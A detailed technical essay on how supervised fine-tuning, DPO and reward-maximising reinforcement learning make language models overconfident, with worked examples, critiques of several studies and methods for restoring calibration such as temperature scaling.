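SFT harms calibration in some experiments, even though it minimises the same log loss as pretraining. The cause must be something that differs between the two stages, such as the text or how often the model sees it. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss compares the model's probabilities with a single correct token at each position, which penalises spreading probability over several tokens. This doesn't explain the harm, because pretraining text also has only one next token at each position, and base models trained on it are well calibrated.

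The text in SFT comes from a different distribution. Suppose a teacher model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and developers always put the likelier answer in the training data. A student that can predict which answer that is gets the lowest loss by giving it a probability of 1. Giving it 0.7 would add 0.36 nats of loss per example. The student is then perfectly calibrated on its training text, which omits the teacher's uncertainty. But if the teacher was calibrated, the answers the student is certain of are right only 70% of the time.

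SFT data may also contain few questions like those in the test. Learning to write emails or follow formatting rules can change a model's probabilities on trivia questions as a side effect. If the training data contain no trivia, those changes don't affect the loss, so training doesn't correct them. In pretraining, the same error would raise the loss on any similar text.

Several results support this explanation. With the amount of data and the objective held fixed, fine-tuning LLaMA on Alpaca harmed its calibration more than fine-tuning it on OpenAssistant did. The researchers suspect that Alpaca's lack of variety was responsible, since its responses cluster together in meaning while OpenAssistant's are more evenly spread, but the two datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them. SFT can also improve calibration when its data match the test. Xiao and colleagues reduced Tülu 3's ECE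 from 0.195 to 0.024 by fine-tuning it on 3,000 questions from the same sources as the test questions.

Work on how models represent text internally provides indirect support. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT and DPO improved performance on data like the training data but made models less robust on other data. If a model becomes less accurate on unfamiliar questions, it will be overconfident on them unless its confidence also falls.

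Developers also often train on a small dataset several times during SFT, which could make a language model overconfident for the same reason that the older image classifiers were. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are well calibrated partly because developers stop pretraining before the loss on held-out text rises. SFT runs that continue after this loss starts to rise lose that benefit.

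The LLaMA experiments are the closest test of this idea, because the model, data and objective stayed the same from one epoch to the next while calibration got worse. In the OpenAssistant run, the first epoch improved calibration on MMLU and later ones damaged it, so the harm came from continued training on data that had initially helped. But later epochs bring more updates as well as repeated examples. Separating the two would require a comparison with the same number of updates on new examples, like the one Carrell and colleagues made for image classifiers.

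Repeating the training data doesn't always harm calibration. Xiao and colleagues trained on their 3,000 questions for five epochs and calibration still improved, though they trained only an adapter, used a low learning rate, and had training data that matched the test. It is unclear why LoRA protects calibration. The adapter may be less able to memorise examples, or it may keep the model closer to the base model on questions that the SFT data don't cover.

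### Examples the model does or doesn't know

SFT examples may also contain facts that the base model hasn't learned. A calibrated base model spreads its probability over many dates when asked for an obscure person's birthday. An SFT example that gives one date trains the model to give that date, but it might also train the model more generally to answer birthday questions with a single confident date. If so, the model would be overconfident about birthdays that weren't in its training data.

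Training on examples the model already knows could also cause overconfidence. If its first choice is right on nearly all of them, it can lower its loss by becoming more certain, because few examples would penalise the extra confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, *Towards Objective Fine-Tuning*, whose title links poor calibration to a model's prior knowledge.

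The two possibilities call for opposite remedies, removing unfamiliar facts from the training data in one case and adding them in the other. A direct test would sort the examples by whether the base model could already answer them, train a copy of the model on each group and compare the copies' ECE. None of the checkpoint comparisons described here does this, so they can't show which kind of example harms calibration more.

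### Separating the data from the objective

In a public sequence of checkpoints, both the data and the objective usually change from one checkpoint to the next. Zephyr's SFT stage used conversations from UltraChat, while its DPO stage used pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. The worse calibration after DPO could therefore come from the objective, the new responses or the additional training. These possible causes can't be separated at any of Tülu 3's three stages either.

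The order of the stages makes it even harder to tell which one causes the loss. In Olmo's Think line, DPO removed only 4 points of variety, compared with 23 in the Instruct line. The Think model had already lost 62 points before DPO, so the smaller drop doesn't show that its DPO stage was milder. Similarly, PPO might have done more harm to LLaMA if the Alpaca stage had not come first.

Experiments that change one thing at a time give firmer evidence, but most so far vary only the data or the length of training within a single stage. In these experiments, SFT with the same log loss improved calibration in some runs and worsened it in others. The evidence that DPO harms calibration is more consistent, because near-certain errors or calibration error rose at that stage in both the Zephyr and Tülu 3 sequences. But this evidence comes from only two model families and doesn't separate the effect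 of DPO's objective from that of its data.

A cleaner test would start two copies of a model from the same SFT checkpoint and train them for the same number of updates. One would train with DPO on pairs of responses, and the other with log loss on only the preferred response from each pair. If only the DPO copy became overconfident, the preferred responses could not be the cause. The Olmo RL-Zero checkpoints were trained without earlier SFT or DPO stages, so comparing their calibration with the base model's would show what reinforcement learning does on its own.

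## Why maximising reward makes a model overconfident

Calculating which probabilities score best under each objective, with the data held fixed, separates the effect of the objective from the effect of its data, which can't be done with public checkpoints.

### A reward of 1 for a right answer

Suppose a model faces a large group of questions that it cannot tell apart. The right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the other 40%, and nothing the model has learned indicates which is which. It has to use the same probabilities throughout, q for A and 1 − q for B. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is

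0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

This rises linearly with q, so the best value is q = 1. A calibrated model, with q = 0.6, is right in 52% of its responses. A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, but its confidence is 1. The same holds with more than two answers, because the average reward is then a weighted average of the answers' chances of being right. It is highest when all the weight is on the most likely answer.

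On the logit scale, the slope of the average log loss is q − 0.6, which is zero when the model is calibrated at q = 0.6. By contrast, the slope of the average reward is 0.2 × q × (1 − q), which is 0.048 at q = 0.6 and stays positive as q rises towards 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would favour a model that produces only the best response. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the model can divide its probability among them in any proportion.

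In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for RLVR. They overlook such ties when they state that every optimal model gives one right response a probability of 1, but ties between different wordings of the same answer don't affect semantic confidence.

Their proof covers a single question with a fixed right answer, where a confidence of 1 would be perfectly calibrated. To explain overconfidence, they add that a model's probabilities change smoothly between similar questions, while the right answer can change abruptly. A model that learns to be nearly certain of an answer to one question will therefore also be nearly certain of it on similar questions where it is wrong. The group of questions that the model can't tell apart is the extreme case of this.

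### Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. Let p₀ be the starting model's probabilities, q the trained model's, and r(y) the reward for response y. The objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β × KL(q ‖ p₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define

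q*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J gives

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. The best model under the penalised objective is therefore the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Different wordings of one answer get the same reward, so the answer's total probability changes by the same factor as the probability of each wording.

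For the group of indistinguishable questions, the reward for each answer is its average over the group. With a calibrated starting model and β = 0.1, the calculation is:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| exp(reward / 0.1) | 403.4 | 54.6 |
| Starting probability × exp(reward / 0.1) | 242.1 | 21.8 |
| Divided by their sum, 263.9 | 0.917 | 0.083 |

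The model's confidence in A rises from 0.6 to about 0.92, while A is still right for 60% of the questions, so ECE rises from zero to 0.32. The share of single responses that are right rises from 52% to 58%, because the model gives its weaker answer less often. But its average log loss on these questions also rises, from 0.673 to 1.049 nats. Moving the confidence back to 0.6 would lower the loss by 0.376 nats, so the model is far from local loss optimality.

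Only the difference between the two rewards matters. The odds of A against B grow by a factor of exp(0.2/β), with these results:

| β | Confidence in A | Calibration error | Single responses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.600 | 0 | 52.0% |
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.047 | 52.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.803 | 0.203 | 56.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.317 | 58.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.388 | 59.8% |
| Approaching 0 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 60.0% |

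As β goes to zero, the model becomes certain and its calibration error approaches its maximum, 0.40. The KL penalty does little to prevent overconfidence on short answers because a model that is certain is not far from the starting model in KL divergence. Raising the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 1 adds only 0.51 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.051 at β = 0.1.

### When the example doesn't apply

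The calculation assumes that the starting model is calibrated, that it can't tell the questions apart, and that training reaches the optimum.

If training teaches the model to distinguish the two kinds of question, accuracy rises along with confidence. At β = 0.1, the best model would then give almost all its probability to the right answer on each question and would be calibrated. This is easiest on the training questions, which the model can memorise.

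If the starting model is underconfident, as base models that reason step by step can be, raising its confidence improves calibration. When A and B are each right half the time, their average rewards are equal, so the optimum leaves their probabilities at 0.5.

Even where the example applies, the model's confidence retains some of its original information. At β = 0.1, groups that start with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 end at 0.917, 0.992 and 0.999. All three are overconfident, but they stay in the same order, so a later correction could in principle recover the original values. At much smaller values of β, all three become almost indistinguishable from 1.

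### The same formula as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for q* as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and q* is the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update.

In the example, the update raises the odds of A over B as much as evidence favouring A by 7.4 to 1 would. But training provided no evidence about which answer is right for any particular question. The rewards reflected only that A is right for 60% of the questions, which the starting model's probabilities already matched. The posterior describes which responses tend to earn a high reward, which differs from the probability that an answer is true.

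A simpler update shows the same difference. Suppose developers sample one response per question from the calibrated model and keep only the correct ones. They keep A for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions and B for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so A makes up 69% of the kept responses. A model trained on those responses with log loss would be calibrated on that data, but it would give A a probability of 0.69 on questions where A is right 60% of the time. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering, applied during text generation, as another way to approximate the posterior.

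They argue that the penalty preserves the starting model's distribution, including its fluency and variety, and they mention well-calibrated uncertainty as one reason to care about that distribution. The worked example shows that the penalty preserves calibration only partly, to a degree that depends on β. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing settings like β.

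### How DPO increases the margin between two responses

DPO uses the same optimum without a separate reward model. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response w to response l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Writing each reward in terms of the trained model, as in the derivation above, makes β log Z cancel. The difference in reward becomes the margin

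m = β × [log(q(w) / p₀(w)) − log(q(l) / p₀(l))],

and the loss for a pair in which people preferred w is −log σ(m).

The slope of this loss with respect to m is σ(m) − 1, which is −0.5 at the start, when m is zero, and −0.01 when m is 4.6. The slope never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the loss for a pair with a single label, and further training always widens the margin. But the slope flattens quickly as the margin grows, so if each step is proportional to the slope, the margin eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

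Repeated labels change this. If 70% of people prefer w and 30% prefer l, the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m).

The slope of the loss is σ(m) − 0.7, which is zero when m = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Raising m beyond that point increases the loss from the 30% who disagree by more than it reduces the loss from the 70% who agree.

A finite margin can still leave the model nearly certain. If the starting model gives w a probability of 0.6 and l a probability of 0.4, the trained model's odds are

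(0.6 / 0.4) × exp(0.85 / β).

With β = 1, the probability of w ends at 0.78. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 7,200 to 1 and the probability ends at 0.9999. The DPO loss is a proper scoring rule for predicting preferences, and the model's margin represents the 70% correctly. But the probability of w need not match either the share of people who prefer it or its chance of being right.

### Testing the theorem in *The Alignment Paradox*

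Huang and colleagues use the slope of the DPO loss to explain why they found models giving wrong answers with near certainty. They prove that, for a question about a fact the starting model doesn't know, DPO drives the logit gap between the two most likely first tokens to infinity and their entropy to zero.

The claim about the slope holds for a pair with one label, but it fails if the data contain conflicting labels for the same pair. The slope also depends only on the margin, so it is the same whether or not the model knows the fact. The theorem doesn't explain why the model becomes more confident in wrong answers in particular.

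A growing margin between w and l also doesn't imply that the model becomes certain. Suppose it gives w and l a probability of 0.3 each and a third answer 0.4. Moving all of l's probability to the other two, in proportion to their current probabilities, makes the margin infinite but leaves w at 0.43 and the third answer at 0.57. The model is still uncertain, and its most likely answer is the third, which DPO never compared.

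The same objection applies to Huang and colleagues' comparison of DPO with SFT. The SFT loss on a single example also keeps pushing the probability of its next token towards 1. In both cases, data in which similar prompts lead to different outcomes limits confidence. Huang and colleagues call the extra factor in the DPO gradient an accelerator, but it is always smaller than β, so it shrinks the gradient at the usual values of β, which are below 1.

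The measured difference between the top two logits grew markedly in only one model, and even there the growth was far from runaway. Over ten epochs on Mistral 7B, the average difference rose from 3.61 to 4.51, so the most likely first token went from 37 to 91 times as likely as the next. Between the eighth and tenth epochs, the difference kept rising while the number of near-certain errors fell. In an SFT version of Llama 3.1, the difference rose only from 1.77 to 1.86, although near-certain errors rose from 102 to 132. In Qwen3 8B, the difference stayed near 2.2, even though that model began with high entropy, the condition under which the theorem predicts divergence.

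This leaves a narrower explanation. DPO has no built-in stopping point on pairs with only one label, so repeated training on them can keep raising the model's confidence, as it did in the older image classifiers.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for a model that virtually disregards minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, an accurate reward model gives the first a slightly higher reward. Without a penalty, the language model that maximises reward always gives the first response.

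With the penalty, the odds of the two responses are the starting odds multiplied by the odds of people's preferences, raised to the power 1/β. Some results of this formula are:

| Starting probability of the first response | Share of people who prefer it | β | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.9998 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
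| 0.99 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.98 |

The final probability matches people's preferences in the first row, where β is 1 and the starting model gives both responses equal probability. A small β exaggerates the majority's preference. In the last row, most people prefer the second response, but the first response keeps nearly all its probability because the starting model strongly favoured it.

Xiao and colleagues stressed the last case in 2024 because it arises even with a perfect reward model. They argue that stopping training early reduces the problem but can't remove it, because the target itself is biased. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, the starting models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread.

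They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because a response's probability shrinks with every token. If so, the measurement is weak evidence of the model's confidence in an answer. Two long responses can have very different probabilities even if they give the same answer in different words.

In their later work on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model gives one of the four labels nearly all the probability whether or not that label is correct. The overconfidence they measured is consistent with this account, but also with the other causes described here. A model that avoids collapse can still be miscalibrated. If 90% of people prefer a wrong answer, a model that matches their preferences gives that answer a probability of 0.9.

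### Reward models that favour confident wording

So far the reward has depended only on which answer a response gives, but a learned reward model's score can also depend on how confident the response sounds. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* with RewardBench, a dataset of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. They added a line with a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, along with a prompt explaining the scale.

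When a reward model compared two copies of the same response that differed only in their confidence score, it consistently gave the higher reward to the copy with high confidence. This was true for both better and worse responses. When the worse response had a high confidence score and the better response had a low one, the model gave the higher reward to the worse response much more often than it did without the scores. A DPO model used as a reward model showed the same bias.

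The KL formula shows how training can magnify such a preference. If confident wording adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, its odds rise 7.4-fold whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that originally used confident wording in 30% of its responses would use it in 76%.

Leng and colleagues also found the expected change in trained models. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, two models with only SFT gave a range of confidence scores, while their PPO and DPO versions mostly gave high ones. In the researchers' own PPO runs, accuracy generally rose, but so did the ECE of stated confidence, and its AUROC fell. Calibration was better when they corrected the reward model but kept the same kind of training prompts, which is evidence that the reward model's bias caused part of the decline in calibration.

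The confidence scores in the first test are artificial, since preference data rarely include them. The reward models must have extended a preference for some other feature of the text, perhaps an assertive tone, to these scores. This bias mainly affects the confidence a model states. In RLVR, a program that checks only the final answer does not have this bias, because it ignores stated confidence.

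### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues identify a related incentive in how developers evaluate models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being right, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

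Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the review score answers this way, including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the software-repair test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might still get a lower grade than a fair response that contains false statements.

This scoring would have a large effect if it were used as a training reward. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of hard questions and responds "I don't know" to the rest, and each answer has a 20% chance of being right. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, the model that maximises reward minus the penalty answers 76% of the questions. Right answers rise from 6% to 15% of all questions, and wrong answers from 24% to 61%.

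A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If the answer has a chance c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. (For 0.75 it is 3 points, although their paper gives 2.)

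Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they acknowledge that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A test score doesn't change a model's weights, so the effect depends on developers choosing training methods and models that score well.

This scoring discourages a model from refusing to answer, which is the clearest way for it to express uncertainty in ordinary text. The scoring does not make a model miscalibrated by itself, because a model could answer every question and still report a confidence of 0.2 when its chance of being right is 20%.

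### Do the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that a model can't easily improve accuracy and calibration together once it is overconfident. Let R(y) be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ(y) be the confidence attached to that response. On a given question, average accuracy and average confidence are

a = Σ q(y) R(y) and C = Σ q(y) φ(y).

Their calibration loss ℓ(C, a) compares the two. They assume that C is greater than a and that right responses tend to have higher confidence, so the covariance of R and φ is positive. A step that raises accuracy shifts probability to right responses, which also raises average confidence. But an overconfident model needs lower confidence to become calibrated. In their formula, the product of the two gradients is

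−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ),

which is negative under these assumptions. They measure the product in a way that depends on how the model's probabilities change, so it doesn't depend on how its parameters represent them.

The derivation holds accuracy fixed when it calculates the gradient for calibration, but the same step also raises accuracy, which can reduce overconfidence. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with an average confidence of 0.9 for right responses and 0.7 for wrong ones. Average confidence is 0.80, so the model is overconfident by 0.30. If training raises accuracy to 0.60 without changing the confidence attached to each response, average confidence rises only to 0.82, and overconfidence falls to 0.22.

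This holds in general if φ stays fixed. Confidence rises by the increase in accuracy multiplied by the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference can't exceed 1, so accuracy rises at least as fast as confidence. The proof shows that the two objectives push average confidence in opposite directions, but this doesn't mean training for accuracy worsens calibration.

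Maximising reward can make a model overconfident when confidence is the model's own probability, because training then changes that probability directly. In the group of indistinguishable questions, confidence in A could rise by 0.40 while the accuracy of the most common answer stayed the same.

Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B, with its longer reasoning mode turned off, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a common RLVR algorithm that samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table shows results for confidence based on token probabilities, averaged over five sets of competition mathematics problems. The third row is calculated from the first two.

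| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| ECE as a share of the error rate | 61% | 63% |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

ECE fell because accuracy rose, and overconfidence hardly changed relative to the error rate. The claim that calibration got worse rests on positive calibration error, which Ma and colleagues define as the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins. Positive calibration error cannot exceed ECE under that definition, but it does in both columns, so they must have calculated it differently. The fall in AUROC is clearer evidence of harm.

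They use the gradient argument to motivate DCPO, a training method that rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately.

### Penalty strength, length of training and choice of reward

If a model starts out calibrated and can't tell some questions apart, any reward that depends only on correctness favours more confidence in its most likely answer, unless the leading answers are equally likely to be right. No finite β removes this effect, but its size varies greatly with the settings.

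The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, while a right answer still scores 1, the difference between the two rewards doubles, which has the same effect as halving β. In the worked example, this would raise the final confidence from 0.92 to 0.99.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so the reward scale changes during training. In the two-answer example, when 92% of responses give A, the standard deviation is about 0.28, and dividing by it raises A's average advantage from 0.2 to 0.73. The push towards A therefore becomes stronger relative to a fixed penalty as the model grows more confident, although a group in which all the responses agree provides no training signal.

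A short training run may stop well before the optimum. If there is no penalty and each step is proportional to the slope of the average reward, raising confidence from 0.6 to 0.99 takes about 7.5 times as many steps as raising it from 0.6 to 0.92. Stopping early can therefore have much the same effect as a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point.

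The tendency towards overconfidence also depends on leaving confidence out of the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards by training the same small models with each. Qwen 2.5 3B was overconfident after training with a reward for correctness alone, but well calibrated with rewards based on the Brier score.

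## Repairing the confidence of a finished model

Anyone with access to an overconfident model's probabilities can try to correct them without retraining the model. How well this works depends on whether post-training kept different probabilities distinct. Suppose a base model is calibrated on two equal-sized groups of answers, giving one group a confidence of 0.6 and the other 0.9. If post-training raises these values to 0.92 and 0.99, a correction can map each one back. If it raises both to 0.99, the best correction gives every answer 0.75. This restores calibration, but the model's confidence no longer indicates which answers are more likely to be wrong.

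### Temperature scaling

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant, the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all options. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and higher temperatures bring them closer together. Raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result, so the method works without the logits. Researchers usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. The constant Guo and colleagues used to repair their image classifier was a temperature.

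Temperature scaling never changes which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. With two options it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, which leaves AUROC unchanged. With more options the order can shift somewhat, because an answer's new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature of Anthropic's RLHF models. The models looked very poorly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. This was consistent with earlier tests of gender bias, in which the RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues called their work a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

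The two-answer example from the previous section shows how such a distortion could arise. If the starting model gives its preferred answer a calibrated confidence p, the optimum under a KL penalty adds (2p − 1)/β to the logit. With β = 0.1, a temperature of about 5.9 exactly restores a starting confidence of 0.60, but it does less well at higher values:

| Starting confidence | After training | After temperature scaling |
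|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.999994 | 0.88 |

Near p = 0.5, the logit is close to 2(2p − 1), so training multiplies it by about 1 + 1/(2β), which is 6 when β = 0.1. At higher confidence, the logit grows faster than 2p − 1, and the multiplier falls to 4.1 at p = 0.95. A temperature of 4.1 would therefore restore a confidence of 0.95 but leave answers that started at 0.6 at 0.64.

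A more flexible correction could restore every row, but it would have to distinguish 0.9994 from 0.99996, which requires exact probabilities. Someone who estimates confidence from 50 sampled responses would nearly always see 50 identical answers in both groups. Temperature scaling would leave that estimate at 1, since 1 raised to any power is still 1.

### Asking the model for a number

Many companies that sold access to chat models in 2023 did not provide token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether the confidence a model states could replace them. They asked five chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, to give a probability with each answer, and compared these probabilities with the share of ten sampled responses that gave the same answer. The table shows GPT-4's ECE on trivia, school science and common misconceptions.

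| Confidence measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The idea of asking for several guesses came from the psychological finding that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Having the model reason step by step before stating a probability did not help. The benefit also varied between models. When Claude 1 gave one guess, its stated confidence was worse on SciQ than the agreement among its samples.

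Unanimous samples may explain part of GPT-4's result. On SciQ, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of agreement among samples only from 0.219 to 0.165, but reduced the ECE of stated confidence with one guess from 0.201 to 0.084.

Later results for newer models are less favourable to stated confidence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, compared it with option probabilities on MMLU. Stated confidence had the higher ECE in three of four models. The worst case was Yi 1.5 34B, with an ECE of 0.272 for stated confidence and 0.162 for option probabilities. In the fourth model, Llama 3 70B, stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE.

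On questions without listed options, stated confidence still has a limited advantage. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three instruct models on four datasets of these questions. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the average token probability in 11 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, but its ECE ranged from 0.18 to 0.48. Developers can also change the model itself by using reinforcement learning to train it to state better probabilities.

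### Using the base model as a reference

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues instead use the base model's confidence, assuming the base model is still calibrated. They give both models the same unlabelled questions and look for the temperature that brings the finished model's option probabilities closest to the base model's.

Fitting the temperature to the base model's probabilities goes wrong on questions where the two models disagree. Suppose the base model gives option A 0.7 and option B 0.3, while the finished model gives B 0.95. Raising the temperature can bring B down toward 0.5 but never below it, so the best match is an infinite temperature. Enough questions like this make the overall temperature too high and the finished model underconfident. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options. With three or more,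 however, a finite temperature can still fit best if the base model ranks the finished model's second choice first.

Their method therefore uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer. On MMLU, it reduced the ECE of the instruct version of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Fitting a temperature to known answers reduced it to 0.097, but MMLU has few labelled questions per subject to fit on. The reference model can come from another company. With the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B as the reference, the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

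The method's assumption is only approximate. Agreement between two models is evidence that an answer is right, so accuracy on the selected questions may be higher than the base model's confidence. The method also applies the same temperature to questions on which the models disagree, although it doesn't use those questions to fit the temperature.

Luo and colleagues also corrected three post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B from the Allen Institute for AI, again on medical exam questions:

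| Training after the base model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO made the uncorrected scores much worse, but after correction the three Brier scores are almost identical. Since the Brier score also reflects discrimination, this suggests that DPO mainly changed the scale of the probabilities, though a gain in accuracy could have offset some loss of discrimination. The results don't show what SFT removed, because the table doesn't include a base model.

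Tan and colleagues extend the idea to answers that a model writes in its own words. The finished model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens when shown the question. The table shows ECE for the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for temperature scaling with known answers.

| Dataset | Model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Temperature scaling |
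|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

Across three models and all five datasets, the method's ECE was on average 42.9% lower than that of the best label-free alternatives. But it left large errors on three of the datasets, where using labels helped far more. Like the geometric mean, an average over tokens can hide one uncertain word in a long answer.

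Tan and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation and gives more direct evidence on whether post-training destroys information. They trained a linear map from the finished model's last-layer internal values to the base model's, then calculated confidence from the mapped values without running the base model again. On TriviaQA, the resulting ECE was 0.039 for Llama and 0.031 for Olmo 2, but 0.139 for Qwen2.5. A linear map can only use information already in the finished model's internal values, so much of the information behind the base model's confidence must have survived in Llama and Olmo 2.

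*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a contrary result for all five Qwen3 models tested. Confidence from the base model did worse than agreement among the finished model's own samples on every dataset, including TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which Tan and colleagues also used. The two studies used different models and different methods of computing confidence from samples. The results may also differ because a base model's confidence is less reliable when a reasoning model reached the answer through steps the base model would rarely generate, but neither study tests this.

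### Which errors can a chat model's confidence still reveal?

Even a badly calibrated probability can help a user decide which answers to check. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most were clearly overconfident, but the models' option probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate.

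Across the models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), while ECE had no clear relation to accuracy. The AUROC trend had exceptions, such as SOLAR 10.7B, which answered 67% of the questions correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.60. Llama 3 8B answered 59% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.71.

Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain below a confidence threshold, which they chose for each model using only 20 labelled questions. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2 and an abstention 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. A threshold uses only the order of the confidences, so it works even when they are miscalibrated. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. But they tested no base models, so their results don't show how much information was lost.

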